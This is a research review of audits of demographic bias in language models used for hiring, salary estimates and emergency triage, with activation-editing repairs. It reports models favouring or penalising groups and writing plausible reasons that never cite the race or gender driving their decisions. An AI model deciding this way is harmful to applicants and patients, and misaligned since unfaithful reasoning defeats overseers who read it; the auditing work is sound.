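Karvonen and Marks tested whether models could infer race without a name by removing the names from the résumés and adding one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. In this line, they named a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) for Black candidates and a predominantly White one (Georgetown University or Emory University) for White candidates. They chose colleges of broadly similar academic standing, with one of each kind in Washington and one of each kind in Atlanta.

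With the Meta details in the prompt, all four open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was about 7.6 points for Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, and 2 to 3 points for the other two. However, colleges differ in more than the race of their students, and the models might have responded to a difference in prestige. The researchers' best evidence that race was involved comes from editing the models' internal representation of race. The edit greatly reduced the gaps, even though the researchers had derived it from other text that contained no résumés.

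### Reasoning that leaves out race and gender

Employers may not be able to catch bias by reading the reasons a model gives. Where decisions showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason.

They then tested Claude Sonnet 4, which was trained to reason at length. With the Meta details and a milder demand for selectivity, it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but the model's reasoning never cited either. Noise may explain some of those changes, but not the overall preference for Black and female candidates.

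In one example, the candidate had about 20 years of experience in government and military computing. When the résumé carried the name Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the skills would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it described the same background as a weakness and recommended rejection. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more informative on problems that a model can't solve without working through the steps. A model can judge a résumé without doing that, so it can decide first and then write a plausible justification.

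In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger retest with résumés from the same source. They built an automated search for influences that models don't mention. One model proposes traits that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and writes two versions of each application, one with the trait and one without. The researchers then apply McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, to the tested model's decisions. They count a trait as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. This standard is looser than the complete absence of mentions that Karvonen and Marks found.

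Across 1,336 combinations of résumé and job description, the researchers found preferences that the models did not mention, for women in five of the seven models and for Black candidates in five. Most of these preferences were between 3 and 5 points. The researchers attribute the smaller gaps to the reasoning that every model wrote before deciding, which fits the drop that Karvonen and Marks saw.

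Some models do mention race, though. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, brought up one race-related trait in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. A mention doesn't prove that race affected the decision, since Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant. How often models mentioned race also depended on how it was indicated. For six of the seven models, the search dropped one way of indicating that a candidate was Black because the models' reasoning cited it too often.

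Outside hiring, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* compared bias in five models' reasoning with bias in their answers, for eleven kinds of bias. The correlation between the two was below 0.6, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for comparing its decisions.

### Editing the internal representation

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Traits such as race often correspond to a direction in these numbers, in the sense that activations for one group lie further along it than activations for the other. The repair moves every activation to the same point along that direction. For race, it works as follows in each layer:

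1. Run the model on short invented decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with White and Black versions of the same person. Average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread (the standard deviation), so that numbers which vary a lot anyway don't dominate, and rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction, u.
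3. Measure how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b. If the White average is at 3 and the Black average at −1, the midpoint is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation to the midpoint. If v is the activation and v·u is its position along the direction, the new activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

An activation at 3.4 moves down by 2.4, and one at −0.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 1. The part of each activation at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every word and in every layer.

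The midpoint matters because zero is not necessarily neutral. In the toy example, zero is closer to the Black average than to the White one. When an earlier version of the repair set the position to zero, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

With the Meta details, the repair reduced the average racial gap to between 0.2 and 0.6 points in all four open-weight models. Mistral's gender gap fell from 6.8 points to 2.4, the largest gap left in this test. In the college test, the largest remaining gap was 2.1 points, and it now favoured the predominantly White colleges. Some individual gaps were larger than these averages. With the request to check hidden assumptions, the repaired Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

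The researchers tested whether the repair reduced general ability using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The repair also changed how many people got interviews, in ways an employer could not have predicted from the method. Mistral's acceptance rates evened out mainly because the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, close to the rate for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates.

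The repair edits a model's internal numbers, which an employer using GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can't access. It therefore remains untested on the commercial models in the study.

### Does the repair carry over to new prompts?

Karvonen and Marks's repair worked on real résumés, even though its directions came from invented decisions. Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar idea. They trained a search to find the part of an activation that encodes race, instead of subtracting averages. The search put that part of one applicant's activation into another's and checked whether the decision changed as it would have if the names had been swapped. For Gemma 2B, the best result matched the effect of swapping names about 85% of the time. Nguyen and Tan then replaced the part that encodes race with its average over all races.

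This repair cut Gemma's bias score by 57% for university places and 38% for jobs. The version built for university places reduced bias for jobs by 63%. But when the researchers presented the same university applications as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the repaired model rejected nearly everyone. When the application stated race outright, bias fell sharply, but replacing the entire activation with an average worked about as well, so finding the model's representation of race contributed little. The repair transferred even less well in Llama.

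Several differences could explain why one repair generalised better than the other. Karvonen and Marks used models roughly four to fourteen times as large and edited every layer at every word, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt. Neither pair tested both methods on the same model, so the reason is unknown.

*Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of models that make recommendations, also gives grounds for caution. Suppressing an internal gender direction cut the measured internal bias in two Qwen models to between a third and an eighth of its former level, but the recommendations could become more sensitive to demographic traits.

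A model can also make equal decisions while its internal representations differ between groups. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found this in mortgage decisions, where altering the internal representation of race could still change the outcome, more easily in one direction than the other. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used a modified version of the résumé test to study a model's internal estimate of a person's expertise. Lowering that estimate reduced the share of candidates Gemma-2 9B would hire from 78% to 53%. They also report that the estimate varied with demographic traits when people asked the models work-related questions, even where the answers did not differ measurably. A model that passes a matched-pair audit with one prompt may therefore still contain information that would produce a gap with a different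 prompt.

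## Salaries, job suggestions and written assessments for one applicant

Besides a yes or no on an applicant, an employer may want a model to suggest a salary, list other suitable jobs, or write a short assessment for a manager. A model may treat men and women alike in one of these answers but not in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models for all three about the same applicants. The models estimated higher salaries for men, suggested much the same kinds of job to both sexes, and described women in warmer and less assertive terms.

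### Twelve versions of each résumé

The researchers took 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection covering 24 occupational fields. They completed each one in twelve versions, with a man's and a woman's version for each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four kinds of cue:

- a name, with Mr., Mrs. or Ms. in front of it
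- pronouns, either he/him or she/her
- a clause about memberships and, for some groups, a language, with the same clause for a group's men and women
- descriptions that follow gender stereotypes, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men, and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women

The male and female versions give different, stereotyped descriptions of the applicant, so a gap between them could come from the description rather than from gender. In an ordinary matched-pair audit, only the applicant's gender would differ.

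Five models received every version: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a large DeepSeek model and two small models from the Llama and Mistral families. Most are older, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5. Each model played two roles. One was a regular recruiter who often relies on intuition under time pressure and has no training in reducing bias. The other was a senior human-resources expert who uses standardised methods and has fairness training. In separate requests, each model estimated an annual salary, ranked ten suitable job titles and wrote a recommendation of up to three sentences. None of the requests named an employer or a vacancy.

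### Higher salary estimates for men

When the prompt asked for a salary based on the entire profile, the male versions had the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the women's average. Men also had the higher average in all six racial and ethnic groups, and the gap persisted across 48 ways of analysing the data. These are averages, so for a single résumé the female version could receive the higher salary.

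Giving the models the role of a recruiter with fairness training didn't remove the salary gap. The gap was smaller than in the regular recruiter role for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, but larger for Llama and Mistral. In another test, Keita and colleagues showed the models the full résumé but told them to base the salary only on the name. This widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations of model and role, including from 2.1% to 4.3% for Mistral as the regular recruiter. The researchers treat this as a stress test rather than typical use because the instruction may encourage a model to rely on the name.

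Differences between racial groups depended much more on the model. In the regular recruiter's role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. On average the Asian versions ranked highest and the White and Native American versions lowest, but this is hard to attribute to race. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Each group also had its own clause about memberships, and some of the activities listed could count as relevant experience.

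### Separating the name from the wording

To measure how much of the salary gap came from the stereotyped descriptions, the researchers drew 300 résumés at random and made four versions of each, for White and for Black applicants. Two were the original male and female versions. Another paired a man's name, title and pronouns with the description from the female version, and the last paired a woman's with the description from the male version.

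Suppose a model estimates a salary of $80,000 for the original female version of a résumé and $82,500 for the original male version. It estimates $81,000 for a man's name with female wording and $81,500 for a woman's name with male wording. Switching to the man's name then adds $1,000 with either wording, and switching to male wording adds $1,500 with either name. Together, these effects account for the $2,500 gap. When the effect of the name depends on the wording, the researchers average the two name effects and average the two wording effects, so the two averages still add up to the gap.

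The table gives the actual results for four models, as percentages of the average for the original female versions. GPT-3.5 is missing because OpenAI had retired it. A positive figure means a higher salary for the man's name or the male wording.

| Model | Role | Name, title and pronouns | Wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Regular recruiter | −0.41% | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | Regular recruiter | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
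| Llama | Regular recruiter | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | Regular recruiter | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Senior expert | −0.19% | 1.49% | 1.29% |
| DeepSeek | Senior expert | 0.45% | 1.51% | 1.96% |
| Llama | Senior expert | 1.99% | 1.68% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | Senior expert | 0.47% | 2.85% | 3.32% |

The wording had a significant effect in all eight rows, but the name, title and pronouns had one in only four: DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral as regular recruiters, and Llama as the senior expert. In those four rows, the name, title and pronouns account for 32% to 59% of the gap, which Keita and colleagues summarise as roughly a third to three fifths. That range leaves out the rows where they had little effect. Over all eight rows, the gap averages about 2.6% and the part due to the name, title and pronouns about 0.8%, which is about 30% of the gap.

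Most of the salary gap in the main experiment is therefore a response to wording that the researchers added. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, and Keita and colleagues concede that some of the descriptions could be professionally relevant. Only the part of the gap caused by names is evidence of bias in the matched-pair sense. The wording would still cost women money if their real applications described them this way, and earlier research found that human referees tend to describe women this way in letters of recommendation.

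### Job lists and recommendations

The job lists showed almost no gender gap. When GPT-4o-mini acted as the regular recruiter, the top five titles for the man and the woman had between two and three in common on average. Some of this seemingly large difference may be noise, so the researchers also sorted the titles by kind of work, such as managerial or analytical. Managerial titles were only slightly more common for men.

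In recommendations written in the regular recruiter's role, adjectives expressing warmth (being sociable or moral) made up a larger share of the adjectives about women than of those about men, by roughly 1 to 2.3 percentage points. Adjectives expressing agency (being assertive) made up a smaller share, by about 0.9 to 2.1 points.

These differences came almost entirely from the wording of the résumé. When the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns, one of 16 tests found a significant effect, and in that test the man's recommendation was less agentic. Repetition explains part of the wording's effect, since a word like "empathetic" in a résumé may reappear in the model's recommendation. With Mistral as the regular recruiter, switching from female to male wording cut the share of warm adjectives by 5.3 points. The drop was only 2.1 points when the researchers excluded the adjectives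 they had added themselves.

### When models also write the résumés

Keita and colleagues chose the stereotyped wording themselves, but models also produce such wording when applicants ask them to write a résumé. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) audited GPT-3.5. The résumés the model wrote for women listed jobs with less experience, and those it wrote for Asian and Hispanic applicants included signs of immigration, such as education outside the United States.

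In *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan studied how language models write résumés and screen applicants. They used much newer models than Keita and colleagues did. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, varying the applicant's gender and holding the other conditions constant. Models then scored the applicants and suggested salaries.

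The résumés for women put more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program could still tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had written a résumé for a man or a woman.

Averaged over all occupations, men and women received almost the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. For an employer that hires only electricians, a bias in favour of women among nurses doesn't offset the bias against them among electricians. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through.

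Both the writing and the screening of résumés contributed to the gaps. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the scores also depended on the wording a model had used to write it. Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking the models to be gender-neutral had almost no effect. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to an expert comment in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026).

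The same expert, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, argues that earlier studies contradicted one another because biases in different occupations cancel out. This may explain some of the conflict, since an audit's average depends on which jobs it includes, but it doesn't fit every result. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) had 22 models choose between two matched applicants, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and found a preference for women across the occupations tested. If the models simply mirrored the labour market, they should have preferred men in male-dominated occupations. However, Rozado's models compared applicants side by side, and first names were the only cue to gender. Either difference might matter.

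The Bocconi project's findings have also changed. In the December 2024 abstract of *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues reported that leading models discriminated against women, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. By the 2026 paper, which includes models that did not exist in 2024, the overall gap in screening had almost disappeared, but models still suggested lower salaries for women.

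### Why pay and hiring can point in opposite directions

When the Bocconi researchers stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries that were 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. Yet the same models gave men and women nearly equal average scores. The pay gap is within the range that Keita and colleagues found with older models and different résumés.

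Comparisons between studies suggest a sharper conflict, in which a model favours women in hiring but estimates higher salaries for men, and the evidence for this is better for DeepSeek than for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit and estimated higher salaries for men in Keita and colleagues' main experiment, but most of the conflict disappears because a man's name alone did not raise its estimates. DeepSeek-V3.1 also favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit, and the DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' experiment, acting as the regular recruiter, estimated 1.47% more for a man's name when the wording was the same. The two teams used different résumés and perhaps different versions of the model, so even this isn't a direct comparison.

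One possible reason is that the two questions ask for different things. A model may treat a salary question as a request to predict what the applicant will earn. Since men earn more than women on average, it could then reproduce the real pay gap, even if post-training has taught it not to reject women. The Bocconi results offer some support for this. In occupations where men's and women's real pay differs most, the gap in suggested pay reached about $186 a month. But when the researchers used names instead of stating the gender, GPT 5.4 reversed the pattern in these occupations, while the other five models still suggested less for women. A direct test would ask one model both what an applicant is likely to earn and what the employer should pay. (Advice to a user about what salary to request is a separate task, which a later section covers.)

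Models' choices also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad for the person. In experiments described in the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), most models chose women slightly more often than men for promotions, university places and loans. Their choices for layoffs, evictions and blame for failed projects were generally close to even, whereas a simple preference for women would have led them to choose women less often than men.

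### Clues that remain after anonymisation

Employers who want to avoid these gaps might remove names and pronouns before a model reads the applications. The 81% accuracy in the Bocconi experiment suggests this would leave many clues to gender in place, at least in résumés that a model has written. *Small Changes, Big Impact* used 18 models to test how such clues affect hiring decisions in Singapore.

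The researchers started with 100 invented résumés, each without a name and matched to a real job advertisement. They left out advertisements that required a particular language or ethnicity. To each résumé they added a short section on languages, school or professional activities, volunteering and hobbies, which suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. A Malay applicant might list the Malay language and volunteering at a mosque, and a man might list building computers. They wrote five variations of each résumé for each of the eight groups, making 4,000 résumés in total.

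On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 at identifying the intended ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 at identifying the intended gender. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from hobbies and activities. But the researchers deliberately used common stereotypes. Real applicants' interests are likely to be more mixed, so their gender and ethnicity should be harder to infer.

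The researchers then tested hiring decisions in two ways. In one, the model chose between a résumé with the added section and the same résumé without it. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group received the top score for a job. The models tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Differences between ethnic groups were larger than those between men and women of the same ethnicity. Asking for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the disparities, and it increased them for some models. In Karvonen and Marks's test, written reasoning had reduced the racial gap.

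Almost any edit to a résumé can affect a model's decision, so a changed decision is not always a reaction to race or gender. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that models that rank résumés were about as sensitive to edits unrelated to demographics as to edits that changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. An audit can allow for this by making unrelated edits of similar size and measuring how much they change the ranking, much as repeated runs of one prompt measure the noise floor.

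Using many different cues for each group also helps, because the quirks of any one name or hobby should then average out. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each combination of race and gender, and put each name on at most 12 résumés. The salary gap they found is therefore unlikely to come from a model's odd response to one particular name.

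## Emergency cases with the patient's background changed

A team at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, gave nine models the same emergency cases with and without a description of the patient such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". This let the team compare each group with a patient whose background the models didn't know, whereas résumé audits usually compare one group with another. The descriptions had a large effect on whether the models recommended a mental health assessment, but hardly any effect on how urgent they judged the case to be.

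The study first appeared as a preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), with 500 cases, 23 descriptions and 432,000 answers. *Nature Medicine* published a larger version in April 2025, with 1,000 cases, 32 descriptions and more than 1.7 million answers. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models in the larger version recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. Some models also recommended more care, particularly mental health evaluations, without a medical reason. The preprint reports the same patterns and their size, though its figures may not hold for the larger set of cases.

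### Urgency, tests, treatment and mental health

For the preprint, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the cases, each with an age, a complaint, a history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians checked 200 of them and revised fewer than 5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and eight open-weight models then answered four questions about every version: whether the case was urgent, which tests to order (from none to advanced imaging), where to treat the patient (from home to intensive care), and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

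For each question, the table shows how many of the nine models gave significantly different answers for some groups, and one of the larger effects.

| Decision | Models affected | Example | Increase over the unlabelled patient | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2 | Unhoused patients, Gemma-2 9B | 3.0% | 0.056 |
| Tests | 4 | High-income patients, Qwen-2 72B | 7.4% | 0.220 |
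| Treatment | 7 | Unhoused patients, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.6% | 0.230 |
| Mental health assessment | 9 | Unhoused patients, GPT-4o | 73.3% | 0.840 |

The percentages appear to be relative to the unlabelled patient's average score, so they aren't percentage points. The change in score is easier to interpret for the two yes-or-no questions. A change of 0.056 means the model called about six more patients in every hundred urgent, and 0.840 would mean 84 more mental health assessments per hundred patients. But GPT-4o's figures for unhoused patients and for transgender men (40.6%, or 0.584) imply different scores for the same unlabelled patients, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

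Averages over all nine models are similar. The largest increase in mental health assessments was about 32 percentage points. The models were more likely to classify Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients as urgent, but by less than 2 points.

The statistical evidence for an effect on urgency is also weak. With 23 descriptions and nine models, the researchers made 207 comparisons for urgency alone, and about ten could cross the 5% threshold by chance. They describe no correction for multiple comparisons. However, their tests did not account for the matching between cases, which makes false positives less likely. The effects on mental health assessments are far too large for either problem to matter.

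### Comparing with an unlabelled patient

The difference between a labelled and an unlabelled patient combines the effect of mentioning any background with the effect of the particular background. Omar and colleagues list five cases in which most models began to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient's background was added. In four of the five, describing the patient as heterosexual was enough. One of these patients was a 45-year-old whose back hurt after lifting a heavy box. But mentioning sexual orientation can't be the whole explanation, because on average the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

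*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) reports results that allow both comparisons. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and nurses in the United States mostly do this with the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers had ten open-weight models rate 352 real cases from a children's emergency department, then rate them again with one line added about the child's background. The table shows how often the added line changed the rating given by one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

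| Added line | Became less urgent | Became more urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7 points less urgent |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0 points less urgent |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 17.6 points less urgent |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% | 13.1 points more urgent |

Compared with leaving the child unlabelled, describing the child as Black changed 19% of the ratings and describing the child as White changed 16%. The net changes for the two groups differ by only 0.3 points, so the 19% figure alone would overstate racial bias. For housing, the comparison with an unlabelled child understates the difference. Describing the child as homeless made a net 13% of ratings more urgent, but mentioning stable housing made the model treat cases as less urgent, so the difference between homeless and stably housed children is about 31 points.

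Qwen2.5-7B gave identical ratings in five repeat runs of the unchanged cases, so noise does not explain these changes. Some of the changes may still be reactions to any added text, since even stating that the patient spoke English changed 19% of the ratings. Testing a line unrelated to the patient's background or health would show how much of the effect comes from added text in general.

A hospital deciding whether to include race in the text it gives a model needs to compare the model's answers with and without the patient's race. To find out whether the model recommends the same care for Black and White patients, it needs to compare answers for patients described as Black with answers for patients described as White.

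### Which differences could be justified

Some of the extra care for unhoused patients may be medically justified. A doctor might admit a patient who has nowhere to rest or keep medicines, even if someone with the same condition could recover at home. The income gap in scans is harder to defend, because income can affect which treatment a patient can afford but not whether their symptoms warrant a scan. However, the audit can't show whether richer patients received unnecessary scans or poorer patients missed ones they needed.

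Race usually doesn't affect how urgently a patient needs emergency care. A few diseases are more common in people of particular ancestry, which is a reason to consider those diseases but not to change the urgency of every complaint.

Mental health is a more difficult case because, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge, depression is more common among unhoused and LGBTQIA+ people. This might justify a brief screening question once the emergency is over, but it is a poor reason to order a mental health assessment for a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, as most of the models did for several groups. The two physicians who reviewed the cases where most models had changed their answer found no clinical reason for an assessment.

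GPT-4o often gave the patient's background as the reason for its recommendation, unlike the models in the résumé audits, which rarely mentioned race or gender. The researchers questioned it about 40 of its mental health recommendations. It justified 30 of them by the patient's background, often arguing that doctors overlook mental illness in vulnerable groups. It withdrew 20 of those 30 when challenged. This is weak evidence that it recognised a mistake, because a model may also back down from a sound recommendation when a user questions it.

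In an emergency triage audit published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Jarrett, Yun and colleagues checked changes in priority against what happened to the patients. Young and Matthews summarise the audit in their pain study. Homelessness, psychiatric history, substance use, frequent visits and age led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. The models' response to homelessness was therefore not simply extra caution for vulnerable patients.

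Other research is less reassuring about race. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) varied sex and race together in a triage study and concluded that many prominent models favour some groups over others.

### Stomach complaints, dizziness and Chinese models

Omar and colleagues repeated their method in two other fields of medicine, and the effect on mental health referrals reversed in one of them. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 invented cases from a clinic for digestive disorders. Each case had one unlabelled version and 33 labelled ones, and the models answered four questions about each version, for a total of 136,000 answers.

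Mental health referrals again varied most. Compared with the unlabelled patient, the odds of a referral were 63% higher for unhoused Black patients, 50% higher for Black transgender women, 49% higher for low-income patients and 48% higher for unemployed patients. These differences survived a correction for multiple comparisons but are much smaller than the largest effects in the preprint. Raising the odds by 63% increases a 50% chance of referral to 62%, whereas a rise of 32 percentage points requires the odds to be at least 3.8 times as high.

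Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, which tested twelve models on 100 invented emergency cases. They again used 33 descriptions of the patient and an unlabelled version of each case. They asked five yes-or-no questions and ran every combination ten times, which produced 2.04 million answers.

This time, the models referred unhoused patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than the unlabelled patient. The difference was 9.1 points for Black unhoused patients and 12.2 for Black transgender women. Low income raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4 points, whereas it had lowered recommendations for scans in the emergency study. The effect on referrals may have reversed because anxiety can itself cause dizziness, so the models may already have referred many unlabelled patients,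 and the rate had more room to drop. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The differences shrank when a dizziness case contained clearer diagnostic information. Aljohani and colleagues also found a smaller effect when they replaced real hospital records with standardised training cases. Adding a patient's race or language changed 53% of GPT-OSS-120B's ratings on the real records and 26% on the training cases. The records and training cases differ in more than clarity, but both results suggest that a patient's background affects a model's judgements more when the medical evidence is ambiguous.

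In a study from China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 cases from emergency departments and outpatient clinics. They stated every patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each of the 32 possible combinations 25 times. Each gap they report is therefore between two stated groups.

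The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, but came mainly from Qwen. The researchers suggest that the models may be refusing to treat people who might be unable to pay. Differences by ethnicity and income were only about one point. Unlike the Mount Sinai study, this one found no significant difference in advanced imaging by income or any other trait. The ranking of the correct diagnosis changed with the patient's background in 11 cases, but no group consistently did worse.

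### Swapping the patient's gender

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, focused on gender and the five-level urgency scale. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from real records at a Boston hospital, keeping each patient's age, complaint, vital signs and medicines. The records contained no names, so they added invented first names that fitted the patient's gender and race. In the second version of each case, they changed the gender and name.

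Flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across five models. The table also gives the gap between women and men in less urgent ratings, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman less urgent, for each time the man was | Gap (points) | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4, women less urgent | 11.9% |
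| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7, women less urgent | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5, women less urgent | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5, men less urgent | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8, men less urgent | 63.5% |

Nemotron changed its answer far more often than any other model, but the gap between its changes against women and against men was small. DeepSeek changed its answer about a quarter as often as Nemotron, but its changes went against women more than twice as often as against men. The gaps for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral are not statistically significant.

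The last column suggests that many of the flips were noise. Removing the name, age and gender, and replacing "he" and "she" with "they", should leave two identical texts, so a model that still rates them differently can't be responding to gender. Young and Matthews don't draw this conclusion. They measured a noise floor directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases. Noise may also differ between the full and the shortened text, so the column gives only a rough floor, but it is high enough to account for nearly all the flips in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Noise can't explain DeepSeek's tendency to rate women as less urgent.

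That tendency was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, and Gemini's ratio was almost 5 to 1. Heart disease is more common in men than in women of the same age, which might justify some difference in urgency. But the gap in risk narrows in old age, while Gemini's ratio for all complaints rose from 0.91 among patients under 45 to 2.13 among those aged 65 and over.

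Checking DeepSeek's urgency levels against hospital admissions did not reveal its bias. Among patients it placed at the same level, the admission rates for men and women differed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. This shows that a level corresponds to a similar chance of admission for both sexes, but it doesn't show whether changing only a patient's sex would change the level DeepSeek assigns.

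*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) estimates sex bias in human triage decisions, which gives a benchmark for the language models. The researchers trained a model to imitate past decisions at Bordeaux University Hospital, then swapped the patient's sex. The model gave patients a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when they were presented as women. Young and Matthews say the bias in their own audit is substantially larger, but they compare this percentage with ratios such as 2.15. If the 2.1% means percentage points, only DeepSeek's gap is larger than the human one, and Gemini's is slightly smaller.

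### Telling models to ignore the patient's background

Instructions against bias have been no more reliable in medicine than in hiring. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews also tried a prompt that told the models to consider only clinical severity and ignore age, gender, race and name. Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but DeepSeek's barely changed. Flip rates rose in the other three models, including a rise from 9.9% to 38.1% in GPT-4.1 Nano. Part of that increase may be noise, which the researchers did not measure for the new prompt. But GPT-4.1 Nano also developed a clear preference, rating the man as less urgent about 4 percentage points more often than the woman.

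When asked to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the nurses' original ratings, and DeepSeek's gap against women roughly doubled to 8.6 points. In Karvonen and Marks's résumé test, the same request had narrowed the racial gap. Gemini's flip rate didn't change, but that is weak evidence of fairness because the model put 93% of patients at the most urgent level.

A small experiment on epilepsy had more encouraging results. For *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) wrote one diagnosis case and one treatment case, each with a correct answer based on medical guidelines. In the diagnosis case, the patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a strong smell. Six models from late 2025 answered each version ten times.

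The models correctly diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of answers about the banker and 13% of those about the woman. The researchers then asked the models to ignore irrelevant facts, without saying which facts were irrelevant. Accuracy rose to 68% for the banker and 42% for the woman, so the gap fell from 45 to 27 points. In the treatment case, the gap fell from 25 points to 8.

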